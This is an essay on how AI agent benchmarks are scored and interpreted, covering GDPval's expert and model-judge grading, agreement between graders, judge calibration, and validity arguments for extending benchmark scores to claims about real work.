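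Having experts review every run would avoid some of these problems, but OpenAI, which recommends more expert grading, acknowledges that it takes a lot of resources. The original APEX-SWE leaderboard required 6,600 runs (eleven models, 200 tasks and three attempts per task). If an engineer spent half an hour on each, the marking would take 3,300 hours, and the designers would have to pay for more marking with every new model. A cheaper approach is to have programs mark every run and engineers review a random sample of the passes. Reviewing 100 would take about 50 hours. If 10 were wrong, the designers could estimate that roughly 5% to 18% of all passes were wrong.

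## Scoring by expert and model judges

One of GDPval's public tasks asks for a stage plot, a one-page PDF that shows a venue's crew where a touring band's five members stand and where their microphones and monitor speakers go. A program could check that the file has a single landscape page and lists every input. It could not easily determine whether the crew could read the drawing, or whether the drummer's speaker is diagonally in front of the drummer, at about ten o'clock, as the prompt asks. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a results page from an independent tester of AI models, shows this task with a model's submission.

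More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 first produced for GDPval contained stray black squares, according to Patwardhan and colleagues. A human expert can see such faults at a glance, and a model that accepts images may too. A test that only checked the text for the right figures could have passed those files. The experts who graded GDPval also considered structure, style and relevance, which are hard to turn into a test.

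Judges can also show designers that a requirement matters more than they thought. When Harvey, a legal AI company, had experts choose between pairs of otherwise thorough legal documents, their choice often depended on whether a document contained invented facts. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's version of Harvey's benchmark now gives no credit for a task if the submission contains a material fabrication, however well it does otherwise.

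### Win rates, points and ratings

In a pairwise comparison, a judge gets the prompt, any attached files and two unlabeled submissions, and decides which is better or calls a tie. If one submission always comes from a human expert, the results give a win rate against experts. Suppose an agent's work beats the expert's in 40 comparisons out of 100, ties in 20 and loses in 40. Its win rate is 40%, 50% or 60%, depending on whether a tie counts as no win, half a win or a full win.

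A rubric gives a response points for each criterion it meets. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from investment banking. An investment firm wants to buy a distributor of heating and cooling supplies, and the model has to calculate five figures for each of two possible sale dates. The rubric has ten criteria, one per figure, and each allows an error of about 1%. For instance, the investors' annual return for the first sale date must be between 29.49% and 30.09%. A judge model marks each criterion as pass or fail, so a response with seven correct figures gets 70%.

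The best model in that study, GPT-5, averaged 67.0% across four professions, but this average doesn't measure how many tasks it completed. A model that meets every criterion on 67 tasks out of 100 and none on the rest would get the same score as one that meets about two-thirds of the criteria on every task, even though the second model might never produce a finished piece of work. Some benchmarks therefore count only the tasks on which a model meets every criterion. This can be harsh. In the banking example, the prompt changes assumed payroll growth from 5% to 7%, and a model that overlooks this one change could get all ten figures wrong.

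Comparisons between pairs of AI systems produce a rating like the Elo ratings of chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that a judge prefers system A to system B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. Only the differences matter, so adding 500 to every rating would change none of the predictions. To fix the scale, the tester assigns an arbitrary rating to one system. A rating therefore shows how a system compares with the others, all of which might do the work badly or all of which might do it well.

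### How GDPval works

To build GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector, they chose about five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks as digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

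Professionals from these occupations then wrote the tasks. They needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten. Each expert based a request on work they had done in their job, attached any needed files and supplied a finished deliverable.

OpenAI used its models to screen the tasks for possible faults, and human reviewers then checked them in at least three stages. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements. Someone from the task's occupation checked that it was representative and that a colleague could complete it with the materials provided. A third reviewer worked with the writer to fix any remaining problems. Tasks received five human reviews on average.

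The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation. The published tasks would take a professional about seven hours on average by one of the paper's estimates and nine and a half by another. Half of them take five hours or less.

For each published task, each model produced three deliverables, and three experts from the occupation compared each deliverable with the human one. That makes nine verdicts per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts didn't know which deliverable came from a model, but they could sometimes have guessed, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

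Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. It was particularly good at layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. When experts preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions.

Patwardhan and colleagues note that GDPval covers only work on a computer and leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. They also count its fully specified prompts as a limit, since GPT-5 did worse with shortened ones. They call the benchmark a limited first cut and warn against using its results to justify personnel decisions.

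### What 47.6% means

The experts compared two deliverables and didn't say whether either was acceptable, so the result doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.1 did 47.6% of these professionals' work acceptably. The acceptable share could be higher or lower, because whether a deliverable wins also depends on how good the other one is.

The paper has some evidence on the first possibility. Patwardhan and colleagues took deliverables by GPT-5 that had lost to the human's and asked other experts how bad they were:

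| Rating of GPT-5's losing deliverables | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Better than the human's after all | 23% |
| Acceptable but weaker | 48% |
| Bad and not fit for use | 26% |
| Catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis | 3% |

So raters judged a losing deliverable usable about 71% of the time. GPT-5's win rate in the paper's cost analysis was 39.0%, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons. If 29% of those losses were unfit for use, they made up about 18% of its work. GPT-5 may therefore have produced something usable about 82% of the time, but this assumes that its wins and ties were all usable, which nobody checked.

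The difference matters a lot to an employer. Suppose a worker has the model try a task once, reviews the result and redoes the task by hand if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time as

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the time to review its work, *H* the time to do the task by hand and *w* the win rate. For GPT-5 this comes to about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, compared with 404 by hand, so the worker saves only about a tenth of the time. This assumes that the worker throws away everything that loses to a professional's deliverable. If the worker redid only the unusable 18%, the total would be about 186 minutes. Neither figure includes the cost of a catastrophic mistake that the worker fails to notice.

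The 47.6% is also a share of GDPval's comparisons, not of an occupation's work. It pools 44 occupations, and the results for each rest on five tasks. The published tasks represent only 208 of the 1,470 task statements in O\*NET for these occupations. They also count equally, whether they take half an hour or 100 hours, and models did best on the shortest ones. An agent that won ten one-hour tasks and lost ten ten-hour tasks would have a win rate of 50%, but the tasks it won would make up only 9% of the working time.

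The result supports the narrower claim that Claude Opus 4.1, given the full context of a self-contained digital task, produced work that experts considered at least as good as one professional's in just under half of the comparisons. That was still impressive for 2025.

### How far the graders agree

Experts often disagree about which of two deliverables is better. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Experts who graded the same deliverable had an average agreement of 70.8%.

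OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It receives the prompt, the files, both deliverables and a rubric, and it agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. The paper describes this as within 5% of the agreement between humans. That comparison understates the gap, because two graders who chose winners by tossing a coin would agree half the time. The experts agreed with each other about 21 points more often than that, and the automated grader agreed with them about 16 points more often, so its margin over chance was roughly a quarter smaller.

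Raw agreement can also be high just because a model is weak. GPT-4o's win rate against the human deliverables was 12.5%. If two graders each independently chose the human's work at random 87.5% of the time, they would agree on about 78% of comparisons (0.875² + 0.125²). Patwardhan and colleagues found more agreement about weaker models and attribute this to the models' work being easier to tell apart from a professional's, but some of it could be chance.

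The automated grader also agreed less with experts about OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models favor their own responses. It couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, in some cases because it had no internet access. OpenAI still recommends grading by human experts.

Patwardhan and colleagues didn't report kappa or a similar chance-corrected statistic because their verdicts form an ordered scale, from loss to tie to win. Caban, however, recommends Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scales, which works with any number of graders, even when different people grade different items.

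Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, published between 2022 and 2026, and found that 26 of them reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. In about 80% of the papers, the agreement measure was missing, incomplete or unsuited to how the grading worked. A common mistake is to use Cohen's kappa when the group of graders changes, because it assumes that the same two graders mark every item.

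These percentages don't describe the field as a whole, because Caban chose papers to illustrate particular situations (purposive sampling). The nine categories included benchmarks with unsuitable measures, failures in safety-critical work, and correct use. Caban coded the papers alone, and then three language models coded them independently. The four agreed closely on which papers lacked a chance-corrected measure (alpha = 0.834). They agreed less about whether a measure was suitable, and their estimates of the share of papers with a problem ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%.

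### GDPval-AA changes the grader and the setting

More recent scores on the same 220 tasks come from GDPval-AA, which differs from OpenAI's original evaluation in almost everything except the tasks:

| | GDPval (2025) | GDPval-AA v2.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | A human expert's deliverable | Another model's deliverable |
| Judge | Experts from the occupation | One of three models, chosen for each comparison |
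| Setting | OpenAI's models with web search and a code tool; other models in their developers' apps | Every model in the same harness, with up to six tools and 250 turns |
| Score | Share of wins and ties | Rating, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600 |

The three judges are GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis labels the submissions A and B at random and increasingly pairs models with similar ratings, since those comparisons are the most informative. The rating formula also accounts for differences in how reliable the judges are. Using judges from three developers should reduce the advantage a model gets from a judge that favors its style, but it wouldn't help if all three judges favored long reports, for example.

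Claude Opus 5.5 leads the Artificial Analysis ranking with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is much more meaningful and corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons.

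None of these ratings shows whether a model's work is as good as a professional's, because the comparison includes no professional's work. The previous version used human work to set its scale, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki page *GDPval-AA v2*. Ratings from different versions also aren't comparable. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests* reported that GPT-5.2 led with 1428 in an early version that used Gemini 3 Pro as its only judge. The 438 points between that score and today's highest don't measure how much models have improved since then.

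### The grant-management case

A rubric and an expert can check different things, as in GDPval's task of designing a risk assessment form for a grants office. Experts can compare the form with the human's version, or a grader can use the task's public 54-point rubric, which covers formatting, headings, length, topics and citations of the federal rules.

Hua and colleagues compared the rubric with the prompt and found two omissions. The prompt requires a tool that works for every type of applicant, but no criterion covers this. A form that made sense only for universities could therefore get full marks even though it would be useless for a city government. The prompt also requires a yes/no question on every topic except conflicts of interest. The rubric leaves out that exception, so a grader who applied it literally could deduct points from a form that followed the prompt exactly.

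Both are evaluation gaps, because the prompt states the requirements. The rubric's designers could close them by adding a criterion about applicant types and writing the exception into the existing criterion.

In a real grants office, someone would also have to approve the form, and the office would have to file it so that an auditor could find it later. Approval and filing appear in neither the prompt nor OpenAI's claims about GDPval, so they are out of scope. A high score doesn't support the claim that the model can manage the whole grant review process.

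Expert comparison covers more than the rubric here, because the experts have the prompt and can notice that a form works only for universities. But each expert gives one verdict on the whole deliverable, so one may prefer a form because it covers every applicant and another because it looks more professional. The win rate alone doesn't show how many experts checked the applicant types, although GDPval's graders did write down their reasons.

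A judge's verdict also depends on what the judge can see. AA-Briefcase, a newer Artificial Analysis benchmark built from business projects that last several weeks, combines the two methods. Rubrics assess points such as whether the model used the correct evidence and reached the right conclusions, while pairwise comparisons assess the depth of the analysis and the presentation. The judges who apply the rubrics see only the submission, not the source files it cites. They are instructed to accept a citation if it is present, specific and well formed, so a precise reference to a page that doesn't contain the figure could pass. In one version of Harvey's legal benchmark, a separate model compares the submission with the case documents.

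### Ranking work and deciding whether it is acceptable

Model judges are much cheaper than experts, and testers often choose one because it ranks responses in the same order as people. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) shows why this isn't enough if the published score is the share of work that is acceptable.

In their example, a worker with paralegal experience rates five case summaries on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means that the summary is usable without edits. A model judge rates the same five:

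| | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 | Summary 4 | Summary 5 | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 of 5 |

The judge puts the summaries in the right order but rates every one four points too low. By its ratings, none of the summaries is usable, although the worker accepts 60% of them. The judge would still get a perfect mark on any test of ranking, because subtracting the same number from every rating doesn't change the order.

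To find out how common this is, Lyu and Thompson used 45,796 ratings from an existing survey in which American workers rated AI responses to tasks based on O\*NET. The workers rated tasks from occupations in which they reported having experience. The researchers compared 4,501 of these ratings with those of 33 judges, each a combination of a model, a prompt and settings. The models came from six families.

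All 33 judges ranked pairs of responses better than chance. The typical judge agreed with the worker on 63% of pairs, and the best agreed on 66%. But a simple statistical method that was trained on other workers' ratings and used only which words a response contained reached 64%.

The judges' ratings were much less reliable as a measure of how much work was acceptable:

| Grader | Pairs ranked as the worker did | Average rating compared with workers' | Share acceptable |
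|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | – | – | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.5% | 3.2 points lower | 3.0% |
| A model trained on the workers' ratings | 59.6% | 1.2 points higher | About 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.7% | 0.9 points higher | 97.9% |

The judges in the second and third rows are almost equally good at ranking, but an employer would conclude from one that hardly any of the work is usable and from the other that nearly all of it is. The choice of judge also changes conclusions about occupations. Workers accepted most of the responses in 68.7% of the 307 occupations with enough ratings, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.3%, or about one occupation.

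A model judge can closely match the workers' average rating and still accept a different share of responses. GPT-OSS-120B's ratings were only 0.12 points above the workers' on average, but it accepted 78.4% of responses. It used a narrower range of ratings, many of them close to 7, so small differences in rating moved many responses across the acceptance threshold.

Lyu and Thompson therefore recommend checking a judge against the quantity the benchmark will report. They repeatedly chose a judge using half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. When they chose the judge that was best at ranking, its estimate of the share of acceptable work was off by an average of 10.5 percentage points. When they instead chose the judge that estimated this share most accurately, the average error fell to 5.8 points and ranking got only slightly worse.

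Another remedy is to adjust the judge's scores using some human ratings. This brought the overall share of acceptable work to within 0.1 points of the workers' figure, but so did ignoring the judge and using the share that workers had accepted in the other ratings. The adjusted scores also explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. A tester who needs only an overall acceptance rate might as well ask a sample of workers instead of using the judge.

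The study can't show whether Claude Opus 4.7 or the workers judged the responses more accurately, because only one worker rated each response. Claude Opus 4.7 may be far too strict, but people recruited online may also accept work that their employer would send back. The workers' average ratings for individual occupations were also very unreliable, so some of the disagreement about occupations is noise. Several ratings per response, including some from people who would have to use the work, would help show whether the model was too strict or the workers were too lenient.

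## How a score supports a wider claim

Even if a judge marks every submission correctly, the score describes only those submissions. A company wants to know how an agent will handle next month's work. To predict this from the score, it has to assume several things about the tasks, the agent and its own office.

### From a performance to a decision

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats this reasoning as a chain of usually four inferences. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain them for tests of doctors and nurses. For example, an examiner watches a trainee perform a procedure on a simulator and scores the performance. From the combined scores, the school infers how the trainee would do on similar exercises, then how they would do with patients, and finally decides whether to let them practice.

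For an agent that reconciles invoices, the chain looks like this:

| Step | What it assumes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from the performance to a score | The marks capture what matters in a ledger | Trials of the grader on ledgers known to be right or wrong |
| Generalization: from the score to similar tasks | The agent would do about as well on other batches of the same kind | A large, representative sample of batches that the agent has never seen |
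| Extrapolation: from similar tasks to the real work | The agent would do about as well on the company's own invoices | Results on those invoices, or a record of such scores predicting them |
| Decision: from the real work to an action | Using the agent is better than the alternatives | The cost of errors, the effect on suppliers, and a comparison with other ways of doing the work |

Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024) explain in *The interpretation-use argument* that the conclusion of each step is the starting point for the next. Strong evidence for one step therefore can't make up for a failure at another. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adapt Kane's approach for AI benchmarks and borrow his comparison with a bridge, which can fail at one span while the others hold.

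The last step can fail even when the measurement is good. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. But doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it often gives a high reading when there is no cancer, leads to unnecessary biopsies and finds cancers whose treatment often doesn't help the patient. It is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment.

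Kane offered the four steps as examples, and Raymond and colleagues describe how language testers have added to them. A benchmark with a broad name needs two of these additions. One, which comes before scoring, is to check whether the tasks represent the activity in question. The other is to check whether the ability the test is named after explains the scores.

ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, shows how evidence can narrow a claim. Researchers built a new test set by following the original method, and models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are good evidence of which models are better at classifying images, but poor evidence of how many mistakes a model will make elsewhere.

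Claims that a machine *can't* do something need premises too. A 2017 competition tested 160 models on predicting outcomes in teenagers' lives from surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for layoffs. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that researchers would have to show that the models were varied enough, the data plentiful enough and the surveys complete enough before concluding that such outcomes are unpredictable. Similarly, someone who says that AI agents can't keep records has to rule out a poor harness and faulty tests.

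### The supported claim in one sentence

A tester can state the supported claim in a sentence that names the system, the activity, the setting, the scored product and the period. Hua and colleagues come close to this form when they say a higher SWE-bench score supports the claim that the agent can write a patch that passes the benchmark's tests, given the issue, the state of the code and the validation procedure.

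For a larger version of the invoice test, with a grader that checks every line, the sentence might be:

*In March 2026, version 3 of the agent, in its vendor's harness, did record-keeping on 200 batches of complete, typed invoices with matching orders, and every line of the ledger was correct for 170 of them (85%).*

Each wider version adds a premise:

| Wider claim | Added premise |
|---|---|
| It would get about 85% of other such batches right | The 200 batches are a representative sample, and the agent hadn't seen them before |
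| It would get about 85% of this company's batches right | The company's invoices are no harder, or the agent copes equally well with the differences |
| About 85% of its ledgers would be ready for the payments clerk | The clerk needs nothing except correct lines |
| The same will be true next year | Updates to the agent and changes in the company's suppliers won't matter |
| The company should use it | The savings outweigh the cost of the wrong ledgers, including any that nobody notices |

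Sampling theory can help with the first premise. If the 200 batches are a random sample, the agent's success rate on batches of that kind is probably between 80% and 90%, but that range is not evidence about the other four rows.

A sentence that omits one of the five parts usually sounds broader than it should. If it leaves out the time period, for example, readers may think it covers every later version of the agent. A sentence with all five parts also shows where a claim should stop when the grading misses a requirement, whether the requirement is an evaluation gap or lies past a scope boundary.

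### When two sound studies don't join

One organization rarely supplies all the evidence for a wider claim. A developer publishes a benchmark score, a customer studies how well its staff catch errors, and someone else combines the results. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that both studies can be sound and still not support the combined conclusion.

In one example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a second study, an application searches a legal database and drafts memos, and lawyers who review the drafts catch 99% of the fabricated citations. A law firm could easily conclude that its reviewed memos will almost always be right.

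But suppose the application's search misses a controlling case (a precedent that settles the question) for 20% of requests. Nothing in the draft shows that the case is missing, and the review instructions don't require the lawyers to do their own search. A fifth of the final memos then have a serious defect, yet both published figures are still true, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the review study counted only invented citations.

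To find such breaks, Reynolds describes each end of an inference with five fields. His comparison of a benchmark with a law firm's intended use looks roughly like this:

| Field | Benchmark | Law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a model | The model with a database, prompts and a lawyer's review |
| Population | New questions written from set templates | Two kinds of research request from the firm's log |
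| Conditions | The test's prompt, settings, tools and grader | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | A correct answer | A serious defect left in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

The two columns differ in every row, even though both could be described as "legal tasks". That label isn't enough for the population field, which needs a rule for deciding which cases count. Where two fields differ, the person making the claim needs to give evidence that the difference doesn't undermine the claim or that one quantity predicts the other. In the example, the firm could have experts list the controlling cases for each request in advance, then count how many are missing from the final memos.

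Vendors of real legal research tools made a similar inference when they advertised their products as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries for both the LexisNexis and the Thomson Reuters tools. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries. The vendors had based a claim about the answers on a fact about one component, with no observations to support the inference.

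### Composition, convergence and replacement

"We have a benchmark score and a local study" can mean several things, and Reynolds distinguishes three.

In composition, the result of one study is an input to the next. If benchmark scores predict the number of defective drafts, and that number predicts the number of defective final memos, a firm may be able to estimate the quality of its memos from a benchmark score. In convergence, separate studies support the same claim, as when a model scores well on a reasoning benchmark and a panel of experts also judges that it reasons well. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the studies used the same source material. In replacement, someone tests the work directly, so the claim no longer depends on the benchmark.

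People often mistake replacement for confirmation of the benchmark. Reynolds imagines an employment-law group in Ontario that tests one application on 400 past requests. Half ask whether a termination clause is enforceable, and half ask how much notice an employee should get. The group decides in advance to accept a final defect rate below 3%, with no citation that fails to lead to a real source. It also repeats the test with irrelevant cases added to the search results. These are some of his invented results:

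| Request | Defective drafts | Defective memos after review | 95% bound on the final defect rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |

The group now has good reason to use the application for termination clauses, with review, and not for notice periods. It hasn't learned whether the developer's benchmark predicts defects. The group tested only one application, whose benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests, so the score can't explain why some memos were defective and others weren't. To test the benchmark, the group would have to run several systems on the same requests and see whether those with higher scores produced fewer defects.

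For a single firm, replacement is usually better because it requires fewer assumptions. But another firm with different requests can't simply reuse the result, and the first firm has to test again after a major update. A benchmark shown to predict defects across many systems and firms would save much of that work.

Choosing the claim in advance matters here because the group could otherwise have seen the results, dropped the notice requests and announced that the application "passed". Reynolds acknowledges that an evaluator can make almost any failed claim succeed by narrowing it enough. Writing the claim down first makes this harder, but a reader still has to judge whether the narrow claim is useful.

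### Studies that join and still mislead

Two studies can match in all five fields and still lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Reynolds describes how this could happen if better systems make mistakes that reviewers find harder to notice. An invented numerical example shows how large the error could be.

Systems A and B each draft 1,000 memos for the same requests, and A has the higher benchmark score. Every defective draft has one defect, either a missing case or an invented citation. Reviewers catch 30% of missing cases and 95% of invented citations, whichever system wrote the draft, and they add no defects.

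| | System A | System B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Omissions | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Invented citations | 20 | 320 | 340 |
| Defects caught in review | 43 | 328 | 371 |
| Defective final memos | 57 (5.7%) | 72 (7.2%) | 129 |

Suppose the review study reports only that reviewers caught 371 of the 500 defects, or 74.2%. A firm that applies this rate to each system will expect 25.8% of the defective drafts to get past review. That is 2.6% of all memos for A (25.8% of 10%) and 10.3% for B (25.8% of 40%).

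The firm would expect B to leave about four times as many defective memos as A, but B leaves only about a quarter more. If the firm accepts a defect rate of up to 3%, it would approve A, whose true rate is almost twice that. Yet both studies covered the same systems and requests and reported their results correctly. The prediction is also right for the two systems combined.

Reynolds gives the correct calculation as a formula. Let *B* be the benchmark score, *D* the condition of the draft and *Z* the final outcome, here a defective memo. Then

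P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ_d P(*Z* | *D* = *d*, *B*) × P(*D* = *d* | *B*)

To calculate how often drafts from systems with a given benchmark score end up as defective memos, we add up the contributions from each possible condition of a draft. Each contribution is how often those systems produce drafts in that condition, multiplied by how often such drafts *from those systems* end up as defective memos.

The first study supplies the second factor, the share of drafts in each condition. But the review study reports P(*Z* | *D*), an average over all the systems. The firm can safely use this average only if the benchmark score adds no information about the outcome once the condition of the draft is known. In the example the score does add information, since 57% of A's defective drafts get through review, compared with 18% of B's.

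The average can reverse the ranking. If all of A's defects were omissions and only 10% of B's were, 7.0% of A's final memos would be defective, compared with 4.6% of B's, but the pooled catch rate would make A look better.

This is easy to fix if the review study kept enough detail to report omissions and invented citations separately. The firm can then apply 30% to omissions and 95% to invented citations and get the right answer for both systems. If the study kept only the total, nobody can separate the two kinds of error. Reynolds therefore asks developers to keep results for individual items, or at least enough detail for someone to check the next claim.

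Averages can hide changes on individual questions in real data as well. In one dataset that Reynolds examines, researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, each of one model on one benchmark, the median change in the average score was less than one percentage point. The median change on individual questions, ignoring direction, was nearly seven points. The averages changed less because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

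Reynolds raises the possibility that stronger systems make errors that are harder to catch, but his example doesn't show how common this is. A firm can find out by comparing catch rates for two or three systems before it relies on an average.

### Can the losses be multiplied?

Caban proposes a much simpler way to combine weaknesses. His formula covers three stages of testing an agent:

*V*_total ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

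*V*₁ is how well the tasks represent the intended ability, *V*₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and *V*₃ is how reliable the grading is. If these values are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, their product is 0.42. Caban concludes that such a test keeps at most 42% of its validity, although no single stage lost more than 30%.

The easiest way to test the formula is to treat the three numbers as shares of valid cases. Out of 100 cases, 30 have an unsuitable task, 20 have an unrealistic simulated user and 25 have an unreliable grade. How many are sound at every stage depends on where the faults fall:

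| How the faults fall | Cases sound at every stage |
|---|---|
| All of them affect the same 30 cases | 70 |
| They are independent of each other | 42 |
| No case has more than one | 25 |

Multiplying the three shares gives the right answer, 42%, if the faults are independent. Otherwise, the true share can be anywhere from 25% to 70%, the smallest of the three shares, so 42% isn't an upper bound.

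Caban says that the formula assumes independence and calls it a conceptual model that he hasn't proved. But he also says it remains an upper bound when models from one company write the tasks, play the users and grade the results. He reasons that shared biases would make the three estimates too high, so the true figure would be lower than their product. That could happen, but shared biases could also concentrate the faults in the same cases, which would make the true figure higher.

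Another difficulty is that Caban doesn't define the three quantities as shares of cases. The first measures the overlap between two distributions of tasks, the second is a correlation between simulated and real results, and the third measures agreement between graders, so it isn't clear what their product would mean. Agreement measures can also fall below zero, and the formula doesn't allow for negative values. In one study Caban cites, agreement among three psychiatrists had an alpha of −0.203.

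Caban advises against using a benchmark's scores for important decisions without independent validation if its product is 0.50 or less. A test with a product of 0.42 would need that validation for such decisions even if 70% of its cases were sound. He couldn't calculate the product for any of the five benchmark setups he examined, mostly because fixed rules do the grading, which leaves no agreement to measure.

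The formula is still a useful reminder that several moderate weaknesses can add up to a serious one. To get an actual figure, evaluators could draw a random sample of cases, check the task, the simulated user and the grade in each, and count the sound cases. They wouldn't need to assume anything about independence.

### Is this just Kane again?

A reader who knows validity theory may feel that Reynolds has added little. Kane already wrote that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link", and he asked test designers to state every inference and assumption, including the assumption that two studies concern the same thing.

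Reynolds largely accepts this. He says that his principle doesn't fill a gap in Kane's theory, and that a complete argument of the kind Kane describes would include the joins. But he replies that the remark about the weakest link assumes the links form a chain. In educational testing, one organization often designs the exam and makes the case for using it. But evidence about AI comes from developers who never see the customer's work and from customers who don't know how the developer ran its tests, so nobody is responsible for the joins unless someone sets out to check them.

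That is a good reason to have a procedure, even if the theory behind it isn't new. Filling in the five fields and comparing them is mostly clerical, and Reynolds thinks software could help. But this work would not have revealed the problem with systems A and B. Someone had to suspect that reviewers miss omissions more often than invented citations, which takes knowledge of legal research. Reynolds also acknowledges that nobody has tested whether evaluators make better decisions with his audit than without it.

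### Claims about capabilities

Freiesleben (2026) makes another criticism in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, arguing that Kane's approach gives researchers too little help in defining general abilities such as reasoning. People who hear that a model reasons well tend to expect it to have the other abilities that usually go with reasoning in a person, but a benchmark score alone doesn't justify that expectation.

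Freiesleben's remedy is a nomological network, a theory of how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. Researchers might start from human psychology and predict that models with high reasoning scores will also have good working memory, while their emotional intelligence will be unrelated. They then build tests for narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, combine these into a reasoning score and check whether the scores of many models follow the predicted pattern. If they don't, either the tests or the theory must change. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because AI benchmarks are less mature than psychological ones.

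Scores that fit the pattern don't prove the wider claim. *Validity* explains that different networks can produce identical scores. For example, two separate but related abilities can look the same as one general ability that affects every task. The pattern can also change as models change. Reynolds cites Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once models trained to reason at length had arrived.

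Test scores that fit a theory also don't guarantee a correct prediction about behavior. Reynolds describes a study by Jung and colleagues that gave language models psychological tests designed for people. Models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism, as the theory predicts. But ranking the models by test score gave a different order from ranking them by their behavior in realistic tasks. For sexism and racism, models that scored higher on the tests tended to show less of the trait in the tasks.

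Work claims differ in how much of this they need. The Ontario group can see whether a memo omits a controlling case, so it can sample memos and count the omissions without a theory of legal reasoning. The same is true of a company checking ledgers. A theory becomes necessary when someone uses an ability to predict performance on untested work, for instance by arguing that a model with a high reasoning score will also handle contract disputes. Freiesleben's network could then give a reason to expect that link, but the person making the claim would still have to show that it holds for the current system in the office where the system will be used.

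## Whether benchmark scores predict usable work

An employer doesn't always need a theory that links a test to a job. If agents with high reasoning scores had handled contract disputes well for several years, a law firm could reasonably use those scores to choose its next agent, even if nobody could explain the connection. This is the best argument for drawing broad conclusions from narrow tests, and a good deal of evidence supports it.

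### Scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared about 100 public models and found that three underlying dimensions explained about 97% of the variation in their scores on standard benchmarks. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its results on simpler, non-agent tests.

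The research group Epoch AI has since compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models. It used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

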